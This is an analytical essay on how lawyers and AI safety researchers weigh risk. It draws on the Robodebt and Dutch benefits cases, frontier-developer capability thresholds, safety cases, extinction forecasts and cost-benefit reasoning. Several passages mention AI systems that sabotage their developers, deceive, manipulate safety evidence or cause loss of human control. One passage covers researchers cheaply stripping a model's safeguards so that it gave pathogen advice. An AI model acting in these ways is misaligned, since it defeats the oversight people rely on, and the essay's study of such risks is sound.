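Dutch parents had the opposite problem with precedent. The tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked claims later. If a parent couldn't show that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs, the authority demanded the whole benefit back, so a parent who had received €10,000 and paid €200 too little could owe the full €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld this all-or-nothing reading for years and lower courts generally followed it, so an appeal could fail even when the parent had made only a small mistake.

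A self-learning model helped to choose whom to check by giving applications a risk score. The Dutch data-protection authority found in 2020 that the model had used whether an applicant was Dutch as one indicator. Officials reviewed the high-scoring applications by hand, but this gave parents little protection because, according to Amnesty International, the officials weren't told why the model had flagged an application.

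Complaints uncovered part of the scandal. In 2017 the National Ombudsman investigated the treatment of 232 families and found it disproportionately harsh. Journalists and a few members of parliament then showed the extent of the problem. The Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing reading in October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry found violations of basic principles of the rule of law and criticised the administrative courts, among others. The government resigned the next month, and the authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

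Both schemes applied a bad rule to many people, and individual appeals are poorly suited to stopping that. Carney understood the law correctly but couldn't bind the agency. The Council of State could have stopped the Dutch repayments but upheld them for years.

### Why courts distrust group statistics

Robodebt treated someone's average income over a year as proof of what they had earned in a particular fortnight. Credit scores also depend on an inference from the general to the particular. SCHUFA's method, as the CJEU describes it, assigns a person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as its members have. Courts are often reluctant to hold someone liable on such general evidence alone, even when it makes liability probable, a puzzle philosophers call the proof paradox.

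The law professor Laurence Tribe discussed an example in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) in which a bus injures a pedestrian who knows only that it was blue, and one company runs 80 percent of the blue buses in town. A civil claimant normally has to show only that her account is more likely than not, and 80 percent is well above half. Yet many courts would reject this claim but accept one supported by an eyewitness who is right 80 percent of the time. Most people seem to share the courts' reluctance. In experiments that the psychologist Gary Wells published in 1992, participants agreed that the probability that the company's bus was responsible was about 80 percent, but were still unwilling to hold the company liable.

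This reluctance leads to more wrong verdicts. In 100 such cases, courts would be right about 80 times if they always held the company liable and about 20 times if they always refused. Someone who cares only about the number of correct verdicts should find the refusal very hard to defend.

The practical part of Tribe's defence was that a claimant who offers only a market share should have to explain why she has no better evidence, and that claimants would have less reason to look for it if courts accepted the figure. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that the evidence must have a suitable causal connection to the event. An eyewitness reports the company's bus because that bus was there, whereas the company's market share would be the same whichever bus had hit the pedestrian.

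Frederick Schauer, another law professor, replied that all evidence is ultimately statistical, since people trust eyewitnesses because they are usually right. This is a good objection to the view that individual evidence involves no generalisation. It doesn't fully answer Thomson, because two pieces of evidence can be equally reliable and still differ in whether they would have changed if the defendant had been innocent.

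David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher built on that difference in 2012 and justified it by its outcomes. If courts punish people on group statistics, a person gains little by behaving well, because her own conduct barely affects those statistics. A Dutch parent would have had less reason to keep perfect records if officials were going to judge her by her nationality. This argument about incentives is probably lawyers' best answer to the charge that they are simply tolerating extra mistakes.

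The paradox is mainly about blame. A regulator who demands more tests because similar models have proved dangerous doesn't have to find that anyone did wrong, so a lawyer can consistently accept statistics as a reason for testing and reject them in the bus case. But someone trained to ask what the evidence shows about a particular defendant may well find a bare probability unsatisfying in both settings. This is perhaps the deepest theoretical source of the divide between the two approaches.

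### An example with 100,000 decisions

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 benefit decisions and wrongly refuses 2 percent of applicants, or 2,000 people. If 5 percent of them appeal and 80 percent of those win, appeals correct 80 errors and leave 1,920 uncorrected. For the same money, the agency could buy a more accurate system that makes 1,500 errors and allows no appeals. The table adds two more possibilities.

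| Arrangement | Errors made | Errors corrected | Errors left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original system with appeals | 2,000 | 80 | 1,920 |
| More accurate system, no appeals | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| More accurate system with appeals | 1,500 | 60 | 1,440 |
| Original system, where an appeal exposes a fault behind 600 errors and the agency corrects them all | 2,000 | 656 | 1,344 |

The figures are invented but not unrealistic. Medicare Advantage is the privately run part of American public health insurance for older people. According to the health research organisation KFF, its patients appealed about 12 percent of refused requests for prior approval in 2023, and about 82 percent of those appeals succeeded at least in part. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so this doesn't show that 82 percent of all refusals were wrong.

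On the outcome-centred approach, the more accurate system is better than the original because it wrongly refuses 420 fewer people. Appeals alone would make up this difference only if about 31 percent of the wrongly refused applicants appealed. This judgement could change if the 80 people who win their appeals are those in the worst trouble, but they may be the least able to appeal.

Under the accountability-centred approach, the more accurate system is unacceptable as it stands because 1,500 people have no way to show that the agency was wrong about them. Outsiders also can't easily check the figure of 1,500. Robodebt's managers were unlikely to publicise their own error rate, and people who disputed their debts supplied the evidence against the scheme.

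The two approaches come closest in the last row of the table. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* likewise argues that a challenge to one decision made with government AI can uncover errors throughout a system. That depends on the agency looking for the cause of each successful appeal and reopening similar cases, which Australia's agency did not do. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) proposes that regulators test scoring systems and that individuals be able to challenge their scores. Testing can find errors that nobody appeals against, including those that wrongly favour an applicant.

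### Cases that nobody can bring

Few people appeal, and a person may not know there is anything to appeal. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* suggests letting affected groups contest a system together. A joint challenge would help with a rule like Robodebt's, which harmed hundreds of thousands of people in the same way, as long as the result applied to all of them.

People who bring a challenge as a group still need a decision to contest. Wang and Barocas (2025) point out in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that predictive systems used for hiring, credit or housing share a function, so rules on notice, explanation and discrimination can cover them all. A general-purpose model might screen job applicants in one office and write children's stories in another. A rejected applicant can challenge the employer's decision, but doing so gives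 her no obvious way to challenge the model's release.

Legal challenges are most difficult when they concern catastrophic risk. American federal courts generally require a claimant to show an injury that has happened or is imminent, and someone who fears that a new model will help cause a pandemic can rarely do so. Before any harm has happened, the main evidence is an estimate of its probability. A court would hesitate to use that estimate against a defendant, but a regulator could use it to decide what a developer must do before release.

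## How safety researchers estimate and use the chance of catastrophe

Safety researchers usually start with a threat scenario, such as a small group using a new model to make a pathogen. They test whether the model can do the part of the work that the group couldn't do alone. They then estimate how likely an attack is and how many people it would kill, and compare these estimates with a threshold chosen beforehand. If the estimates exceed it, the developer has to add a safeguard or stop.

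Estimating likelihood is by far the weakest step. AI companies largely avoid it by using thresholds based on what a model can do, but it is harder for governments to avoid because they have to justify the cost of a rule to people who doubt the danger.

### Capability thresholds and if-then commitments

A risk threshold sets a limit on how likely a given harm may be. Aviation regulators, for example, accept a type of failure that would destroy an airliner only if engineers expect it to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support that figure with records of how often parts fail, but nobody has comparable records for AI-assisted pandemics. A capability threshold instead describes something a model can do that calls for stronger safeguards, and a company can at least try to test whether its model can do it.

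Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, has four capability thresholds. For each one, Anthropic gives its own plan and a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry.

| What AI systems can do | Anthropic's own plan | What every frontier developer should be able to argue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its current filters, access controls and security | Individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
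| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | The same, even for well-funded groups |
| Carry out sabotage in places that rely on them heavily | Report on the systems' abilities and tendencies, and on how it monitors them | The systems won't irreversibly raise the odds of a later catastrophe |
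| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, above all in AI | Log and analyse all critical AI development, test for misalignment and pursue ambitious security research | No user, employee or AI system is likely to cause a catastrophe, even if a leading state backs the user |

The fourth threshold, the most exact, is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. The company would also treat it as met if AI made two years' progress in one and automation was plausibly a large part of the reason. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold, so two years' progress in one would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

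The threshold for new weapons requires more judgement to apply. A model meets it if it could replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists on a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs. No one is going to test this directly, so the company has to infer the answer from safer tests.

People call rules like these if-then commitments, because the developer promises certain safeguards if a model passes the threshold. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recommends that Chinese regulators make them compulsory. It describes a voluntary framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI with two kinds of threshold. A model that approaches a "yellow line" gets more oversight, and one that crosses a "red line" may face limits on further development or release.

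Deciding early helps because the company doesn't yet have a finished product to lose. OpenAI, for example, paused some work on Astra within days of the test results. A company without a policy already in place would probably have taken longer. The relevant threshold, which OpenAI calls Critical, covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also covers a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

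The disadvantage is that the company can rewrite the promise. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It replaced that commitment in February 2026, and will now follow its industry-wide recommendations only where it is confident that competitors are doing the same. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

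Anthropic could be right about total risk, since a pause by one company may do little to reduce it. But every other developer can make the same argument, and a commitment that lapses under competition offers the least protection when competition is most intense. The people who relied on Anthropic's old promise also had no obvious way to enforce it.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. The burden of proof is on the operator rather than the regulator. The "strong argument" that Anthropic wants from frontier developers works in much the same way.

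While AI models are weak, a developer can simply argue that they aren't capable of sabotaging the company that uses them. Once models are more capable, the developer would need other evidence, for example that code review and restricted access leave few opportunities for sabotage, that staff monitor the models, and that the models show no tendency to deceive. When AI systems do much of the research behind the safety case, Anthropic wants developers to consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence.

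Developers need arguments partly because simple tests are becoming less able to rule out dangerous capabilities. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded in its log of policy changes that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. But it admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like, so it published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. That was a sensible precaution, although outsiders find an argument harder to check than a test score. Anthropic accepts that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument, and thinks third parties should eventually decide.

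### Where the probabilities come from

Testing a model can show whether it gives useful advice on making a pathogen, but not how many people want to make one or how often they would succeed. Researchers estimate the chance of catastrophe using forecasting tournaments, surveys, and calculations that multiply the probabilities of several steps.

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He multiplied six probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps had happened:

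- people become able to build sufficiently capable AI agents (65 percent);
- they have strong incentives to do so (80 percent);
- safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones (40 percent);
- some unsafe systems seek power in very damaging ways (65 percent);
- humanity permanently loses control as a result (40 percent);
- this amounts to an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

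Carlsmith's estimates for the steps multiply to about 5 percent. He called that figure highly unstable and later raised it to more than 10 percent. Small disagreements about each step can change the result a lot. Someone who thought each step a fifth less likely would get about 1.3 percent instead of 5.

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates allowed for uncertainty about the inputs. His best estimate was 1.6 percent, and he thought the true risk was more likely than not to be below 3 percent. He warned that averages can mislead when the possible values differ so much. That warning is fair when describing the most likely world, but expected loss depends on the average. For example, if the risk has a 90 percent chance of being 0.1 percent and a 10 percent chance of being 20 percent, it is probably tiny, but the average is about 2 percent.

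In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on shorter-range questions) spent months trying to persuade one another. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. In a world of eight billion people, those chances equal 240 million and about 30 million expected deaths. Estimates varied more within the groups than between them. A quarter of the experts gave 12 percent or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave a number close to zero.

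The superforecasters' lower figure deserves somewhat less trust now that AI systems have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which they did in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and the experts had put it at 8.6 percent. But forecasters who underestimated how fast AI would improve could still be right about whether it will kill everyone.

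In the largest survey, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome was 5 percent. This does little to settle how likely catastrophe is, because most of the researchers it invited did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually worried about the subject or interested in it.

### Whether governments should use them

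Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't use these probabilities at all. A forecaster can justify a probability from similar past events, as car insurers do, or from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids. There are no similar events and no reliable theory for extinction from AI, so the forecaster has to rely on personal judgement, which a good track record might still support.

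Narayanan and Kapoor think that track records can't help either. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1 percent, so she would make a one-in-a-million disaster look 10,000 times likelier than it is. Yet under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts before the accurate forecaster had a 95 percent chance of being ahead. The number is that large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, it would take about 100,000 by a rough calculation, which is still far more than a human forecaster could make.

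They also make an argument about legitimacy that many lawyers would recognise. A state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and a guess that reasonable people can reject is not enough. This objection would apply to a law that banned the release of open models (ones anybody can download and modify) based on a median estimate of 3 percent, but not to a voluntary framework, because a company may use whatever forecasts it likes in its own decisions.

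Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, only in vaguer words. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor believe restricting AI development would increase the danger, and she asks by how much. Hickman worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 70 percent thirteen days before it happened, while some commentators were predicting peace. That forecast is good evidence that people can estimate the chance of a war, but only weak evidence that they can do the same for extinction.

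One advantage of using numbers is that other people can catch mistakes in them. In one of Hickman's examples, a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack at 1 percent. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the chance of catastrophe to one in a thousand. These beliefs are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already comes to one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original estimate. Hickman doesn't mention the inconsistency, but nobody could have found it if the sceptic had just said "very unlikely".

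In their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor propose choosing policies that help under many views of AI, such as early-warning systems and more research on risks. This works well until the views conflict. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models because they fear that a few companies will otherwise control the technology, but they concede that open models could make a superintelligent AI harder to contain. A government choosing between those dangers needs some idea of how likely each one is. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no current estimate can justify a very costly law by itself, but a government that refuses to estimate the risks still has to choose between them.

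### What risk regulation leaves out

Kaminski's objections to risk regulation in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) would remain even with better risk estimates. Risk regulation treats possible harms as risks to assess and reduce, usually before they occur. Kaminski thinks it may be a reasonable fit for AI. In Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, she points out that AI harms are often widespread, hard to trace to a cause and still in the future, which makes lawsuits difficult. But she argues that lawmakers who borrow the tools of risk regulation also take on its "policy baggage".

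One problem with risk regulation is that it usually assumes people will use the technology and tries to make it safer, when the better answer may be not to use it. Anthropic's table fits this description because the company's own plans consist mostly of safeguards, monitoring and reports. The criticism applies less well to safety researchers who want companies to stop training more powerful models, since calculating expected loss does not rule out a ban.

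Risk regulation also favours harms that officials can quantify. Kaminski is mainly concerned with harms to privacy, dignity and equality, but one of her examples should worry safety researchers too. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to consider terrorist attacks because it could not quantify the risk.

Numbers can also hide political choices. When American regulators had to infer safe human doses of possible carcinogens from animal studies, they settled on a safety factor of 100. The figure looked scientific, but it reflected a view about how much caution people deserved. Anthropic makes a similar choice when it uses a factor of five for the cost of replacing its researchers, and when it judges whether a model's benefits to the world justify its risks. The public may want a say in that judgment. Budish (2021) had already argued in *AI's Risky Business* that people affected by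 AI should discuss such questions openly, and that programmers' need for exact instructions pushes policymakers towards false certainty.

Finally, Kaminski objects that risk regulation rarely compensates people who are harmed. It can even prevent compensation. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked injured patients' claims under state law. Lawmakers can avoid this by keeping liability alongside regulation, so the objection is more a reason to draft laws carefully than to give up on assessing risks.

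Much of the disagreement over AI laws arises, in her view, because people mean different things by risk regulation. She distinguishes four models.

| Model | How it works | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantitative assessment | Officials measure harms and usually weigh costs against benefits | US federal agencies from the 1960s to the 1980s |
| Democratic oversight | The public sees an assessment and can debate it before a project begins | Environmental impact statements in the US |
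| Allocation by risk | A regulator ranks activities by risk and concentrates on the worst | Britain's Hampton Report, and the draft EU AI Act |
| Enterprise risk management | A company continually assesses and reduces its own risks, sometimes with official guidance | The AI risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency |

Enterprise risk management and democratic oversight can conflict. A company may look less hard for problems if it has to publish what it finds, but the public can't hold it to account if it publishes nothing. Anthropic's policy is mostly enterprise risk management, with published reports adding some democratic oversight. A campaigner who expects an environmental impact statement will be disappointed by the policy even if it works as designed.

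### AlgorithmWatch's objection

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, thinks the focus on catastrophe also serves AI companies. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp argue that firms can look responsible by funding research on superintelligence while avoiding responsibility for the harm they are doing now. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to treating artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities) as inevitable and to multiplying a speculative probability by a nearly unlimited number of future people. By that calculation, even a 1 percent chance of extinction outweighs any violation of the rights of people alive today.

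Some philosophers object to the arithmetic, but the case for preventing catastrophe doesn't depend on it, because one percent of the present population is already 80 million people. A rule that halts work on a flagship model costs its developer money, so the claim that companies face no near-term cost is too strong.

There is little evidence that concern about existential risk displaces concern about present harms. Müller and Spielkamp cite the $336 million that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, has spent on AI safety, and the kinds of researcher that AI companies advertise for. This shows what those organisations care about, but not that courts or regulators have neglected present harms as a result. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, in which reading about existential risk did not make participants less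 worried about immediate harms. Displacement may still happen in parliaments, however, because legislators have limited time.

Müller and Spielkamp argue more convincingly that safety researchers may neglect one route to disaster because it is hard to quantify. Rights violations could weaken democracy, and a weakened democracy could fail to cooperate against a serious threat. As part of its alternative, AlgorithmWatch proposes assessing AI's effects on fundamental rights, with input from a wide range of people and an account of the methods' limits.

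### Legal scholars who accept the aggregate view

Some legal scholars have reached conclusions close to the safety researchers' while still caring about present harms. In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), Noam Kolt starts from events that are rare, extreme and easy to explain only afterwards, such as the 2008 financial crisis. He argues that the market won't prevent AI disasters of this kind, because developers compete on performance and would bear little of the harm to society.

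Kolt found three gaps in the American and European proposals of the time. They did little about general-purpose systems, which can carry a single flaw into many different products, the spread of AI to people who would misuse it, or damage to institutions such as elections. No individual applicant or claimant is in a position to complain about damage to institutions. The EU has since narrowed the first gap. According to Zhang and colleagues, the EU uses its code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models to ask developers to define risk tiers, including at least one that no existing model has reached.

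Kolt proposes five principles. Regulators should:

- make anticipating large-scale harm an explicit goal;
- use several different strategies that are unlikely to fail together;
- choose strategies that can grow with the technology;
- keep experimenting with new ones;
- give more weight to the worst outcomes when they compare costs and benefits.

Most of this is possible without a trustworthy probability, so it partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor. The last principle is harder to apply without one, because a regulator has to decide which worst outcomes are likely enough to count.

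Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), go further and argue that law should regulate the technology itself, including research and development. They begin with an experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent about $200 removing the safeguards from a model that Meta had trained for an estimated $5 million. The original model refused to help someone obtain the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it, but the altered model gave step-by-step advice. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that instructions are not the hardest part of making a biological weapon, so the experiment is better evidence that safeguards are easy to remove than that an attack was close.

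It also shows why they thought laws for each application were inadequate. A rule about how people may use a model does little to stop a user who already intends mass murder. Meta also could not take back a file that people had copied. Developers can't list a model's uses in advance, because training produces abilities that nobody planned, such as one language model's ability to play chess well. Some dangers may also arise before a model has any application to regulate. Anthropic expects the risk of sabotage to appear first inside AI companies, where models could influence how their successors are trained and tested.

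Arbel and colleagues admit that both the costs and the benefits of AI are uncertain. They conclude that governments should follow a precautionary approach, in which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying protection against serious harm. This conclusion also requires the claim that some possible harms are too large or too permanent to risk, because uncertainty alone could equally mean that strict rules would sacrifice enormous benefits. How much caution that claim justifies depends on the decision rule a government adopts.

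Their list of harms ranges from discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy to extinction, and they propose combining oversight before release with lawsuits and international agreements. Victims could still sue under this scheme, which answers one of Kaminski's objections.

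## How much precaution a small chance of catastrophe justifies

Suppose a frontier model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion loss, and a safeguard costing $500 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would reduce the expected annual loss from $1 billion to $500 million, so its expected benefit equals its cost. These figures are invented, and nobody could measure a real probability this precisely. The table shows how the result changes if the probability estimate is wrong by a factor of ten.

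| True annual chance | Expected loss without the safeguard | Benefit of halving it | Result at a cost of $500 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $5 billion | Benefit is ten times the cost |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $500 million | Benefit equals the cost |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | $50 million | Cost is ten times the benefit |

Errors this large are quite possible. The AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament differed almost eightfold on the chance of extinction.

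A government could use cost-benefit analysis, the precautionary principle or a proportionality test to decide whether to require the safeguard. Supporters of the outcome-centred approach favour cost-benefit analysis when there is a usable estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and often turn to the precautionary principle when there isn't. Supporters of the accountability-centred approach favour a proportionality test, because it requires the government to justify a rule to whoever bears the burden. But lawyers weigh costs and benefits too, as in Learned Hand's test for negligence.

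### What a precaution is worth

Judge Learned Hand set out his formula for liability in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. In January 1944 a barge called the Anna C broke loose from a Manhattan pier, hit a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. A tug's crew had failed to secure the barge properly, but the bargee, who was supposed to look after it, had been away for 21 hours. Under Hand's formula, the owner is liable if the burden of adequate precautions (B) is less than the probability of the barge breaking away (P) times the gravity of the resulting injury (L).

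Hand never put numbers into the formula. He held that in a busy wartime harbour, a bargee without an excuse should be aboard during daylight working hours. He counted only the losses that this precaution would have prevented. A bargee on board couldn't have stopped the collision, but he could have called two nearby tugs with pumps, so the court reduced the owner's compensation only for the sinking. The same limit applies to the $500 million safeguard. P times L is $1 billion, twice the cost, but the safeguard prevents only half of that expected loss. A developer who left it out would narrowly escape liability, because the burden equals the benefit and Hand's test requires the burden to be less.

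American regulators include deaths in such a calculation by using the value of a statistical life, which reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The economist Charles Jones (2025) reports in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that US agencies routinely use about $10 million or more. At $10 million per death, a $10 trillion loss is equivalent to a million deaths.

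Economists also discount future costs and benefits. This hardly affects the case for the safeguard if each year's spending reduces the same year's risk, but it matters a great deal when the harm comes later. At 5 percent a year, a $10 trillion loss 30 years away counts as about $2.3 trillion today. The law professor Michael Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, calculates that a trillion-dollar loss 500 years away counts as little more than $25. He also points out that adding up the value of everyone alive understates the harm of extinction, because it leaves out the people who would never be born.

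Richard Posner, a federal judge and a leading figure in law and economics, applied this kind of reasoning to catastrophes. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (Posner, 2006), he imagines a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century, or 2,500 a year on average. Warning systems would easily be worth their cost, but moving people away from most coasts would not, because the annual cost has to be compared with the expected annual loss, not with all 250,000 deaths.

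Posner's 2004 book *Catastrophe* covers asteroids, particle colliders, climate change and bioterrorism. Reviewing the book in *The Big One*, Parson (2007) agrees that all four risks deserve more effort but finds that Posner applies his framework unevenly and relies on a different argument for each. Posner set aside superintelligent machines because he thought they would need decades of scientific progress, and two decades have passed since then.

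A cost-benefit calculation can settle little when the probability of catastrophe is hard to estimate, as with the collider that started up at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2000. Some people worried that it could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Most experts thought this vanishingly unlikely on theoretical grounds. Brookhaven's assessors also used astronomical evidence to limit the probability, and their upper bounds ranged from 1 in 50,000 a year to 1 in 500 billion, depending on the assumptions. For eight billion people, those bounds equal 160,000 expected deaths a year and about one every 60 years. The physicist Adrian Kent (2002) objected that such bounds, which reassured some of his colleagues, are no longer reassuring when converted into expected deaths. However, an upper bound isn't a best estimate, and the true probability may well have been zero.

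Governments aren't consistent about such risks either. *Agencies and Science Experiment Risk* (Johnson 2016) points out that US agencies often act when a private company creates a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person, but can be much more tolerant of risks from their own experiments.

### When the worst outcomes dominate

The safeguard example has only one possible loss, but a real catastrophe could be much worse than $10 trillion. Suppose a loss ten times larger is always ten times less likely, so a $100 trillion loss has a 1-in-100,000 chance. Each larger loss then adds another $1 billion to the expected loss, and the total keeps growing. If each tenfold larger loss were instead a thousand times less likely, the next two would add only $10 million and $100,000, and an analyst could safely ignore the rest. Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when extreme outcomes stay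 relatively likely.

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argues that unprecedented disasters tend to have fat tails, because people have too little experience of extreme events to know how rare they are. He also assumes that extra consumption becomes more valuable, without limit, as people approach having nothing. Together, these assumptions make the expected value of extra consumption infinite, a result he calls the dismal theorem. To get a finite answer, the analyst has to put a value on avoiding the end of civilisation, and that value can decide the result. In one of Weitzman's examples, it is worth giving up about 83 percent of consumption to avoid a 0.5 percent chance of a life-ending catastrophe.

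Weitzman put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5 percent, based on what he admitted were "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". He thought that anyone who left such outcomes out of a cost-benefit analysis should have to explain why they didn't matter. His list of other possible catastrophes included "runaway computer systems", though he felt that none was nearly as critical as climate change.

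In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, William Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem depends on very strong assumptions. If having nothing is infinitely bad, a society should spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid no matter how unlikely it is to hit, which no real society would do.

Nordhaus also worked out how fat the tail would have to be for the expected value of extra consumption to be infinite. In his simplified version, k measures how quickly disasters become rarer as consumption falls towards zero (a lower k means a fatter tail), and α measures aversion to risk. The expected value is infinite only if α is at least k + 1. Using economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, among other data, he estimated k at about 2.3 to 4.5. If k is 3, α has to be at least 4, which he considered higher than people's normal aversion to risk.

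This is weak evidence about AI, because those countries suffered wars and slumps while most of the world continued to function. Nordhaus's point about policy is harder to answer. The theorem doesn't include any policies, and outcomes that no available policy can prevent shouldn't affect the choice between policies, however bad those outcomes are. A developer considering the $500 million safeguard therefore needs to know which losses it would prevent. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was "far more committed" to his basic ideas than to the particular model. One of those ideas survives Nordhaus's criticism: an analyst who leaves out a disaster because its probability is unknown in effect sets that probability at zero.

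### Jones's calculation for AI

Jones asks how much the United States should spend to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. His March 2025 draft uses these baseline inputs:

| Input | Baseline value |
| --- | --- |
| Chance of extinction without extra spending | 1 percent, once, after ten years |
| Share of the risk that spending could remove | Half |
| Effect of spending one full year's GDP | Removes half of the removable risk |
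| Value of an average American's remaining life | $10 million, or about 180 years' consumption |
| Value placed on future generations | None |

In the model, optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. When Jones varied the inputs in 10 million simulations, the average optimal amount was 8.1 percent of GDP, but in about a third of the simulations it was zero. It also falls to zero if the risk is 0.1 percent and the other inputs stay the same. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

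The baseline answer of 15.8 percent of GDP a year doesn't seem to follow from the inputs. Ten years of spending at that rate costs 1.58 years' GDP, or about $134,000 per person. Reducing the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 per person if a life is worth $10 million. The model appears to measure spending in ten-year blocks of income and the value of life in single years of consumption, which would overstate the benefit tenfold. Calculated directly, the first dollar spent yields about 40 cents of benefit, and the risk would have to be about 2.5 percent before any spending paid for itself. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave 5 percent, so there could still be a good case for spending a lot, but it depends on that probability and on a guess about how much the spending would reduce the risk.

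Jones's choice to ignore future generations has a political advantage. Shulman and Thornley argue that one prominent version of longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future should be a leading moral priority, would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They don't think a democratic government could adopt that version, but they think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

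A regulator can also decide how much precaution to require without putting a price on catastrophe. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), the regulator limits how much service an AI company's customers can lose and how long development can be delayed, then makes catastrophe as unlikely as possible within those limits. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in one scenario and from 25 to 14 percent in another. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. More usefully, the conditions under which taking computing power from customers sacrifices less than taking it from elsewhere are the same in both scenarios. A regulator can therefore sometimes choose between safeguards without knowing the probability of catastrophe, but someone still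 has to decide how much service customers should lose.

Rose-Ackerman (2011), in *Putting Cost-Benefit Analysis in Its Place*, thinks governments should use cost-benefit analysis only in areas where it works. She considers it poorly suited to problems such as climate change and nuclear accidents, which can have catastrophic and irreversible effects.

### Precaution with and without evidence

The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. Governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A government applying this principle to AI could require the $500 million safeguard before anyone had proved the danger, but would still have to ask whether it was cost-effective.

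Strong versions of the precautionary principle require anyone who wants to do something risky to prove that it is safe. Under such a rule, a developer probably couldn't release an AI model if a 1-in-20,000 annual chance of disaster remained even with a safeguard.

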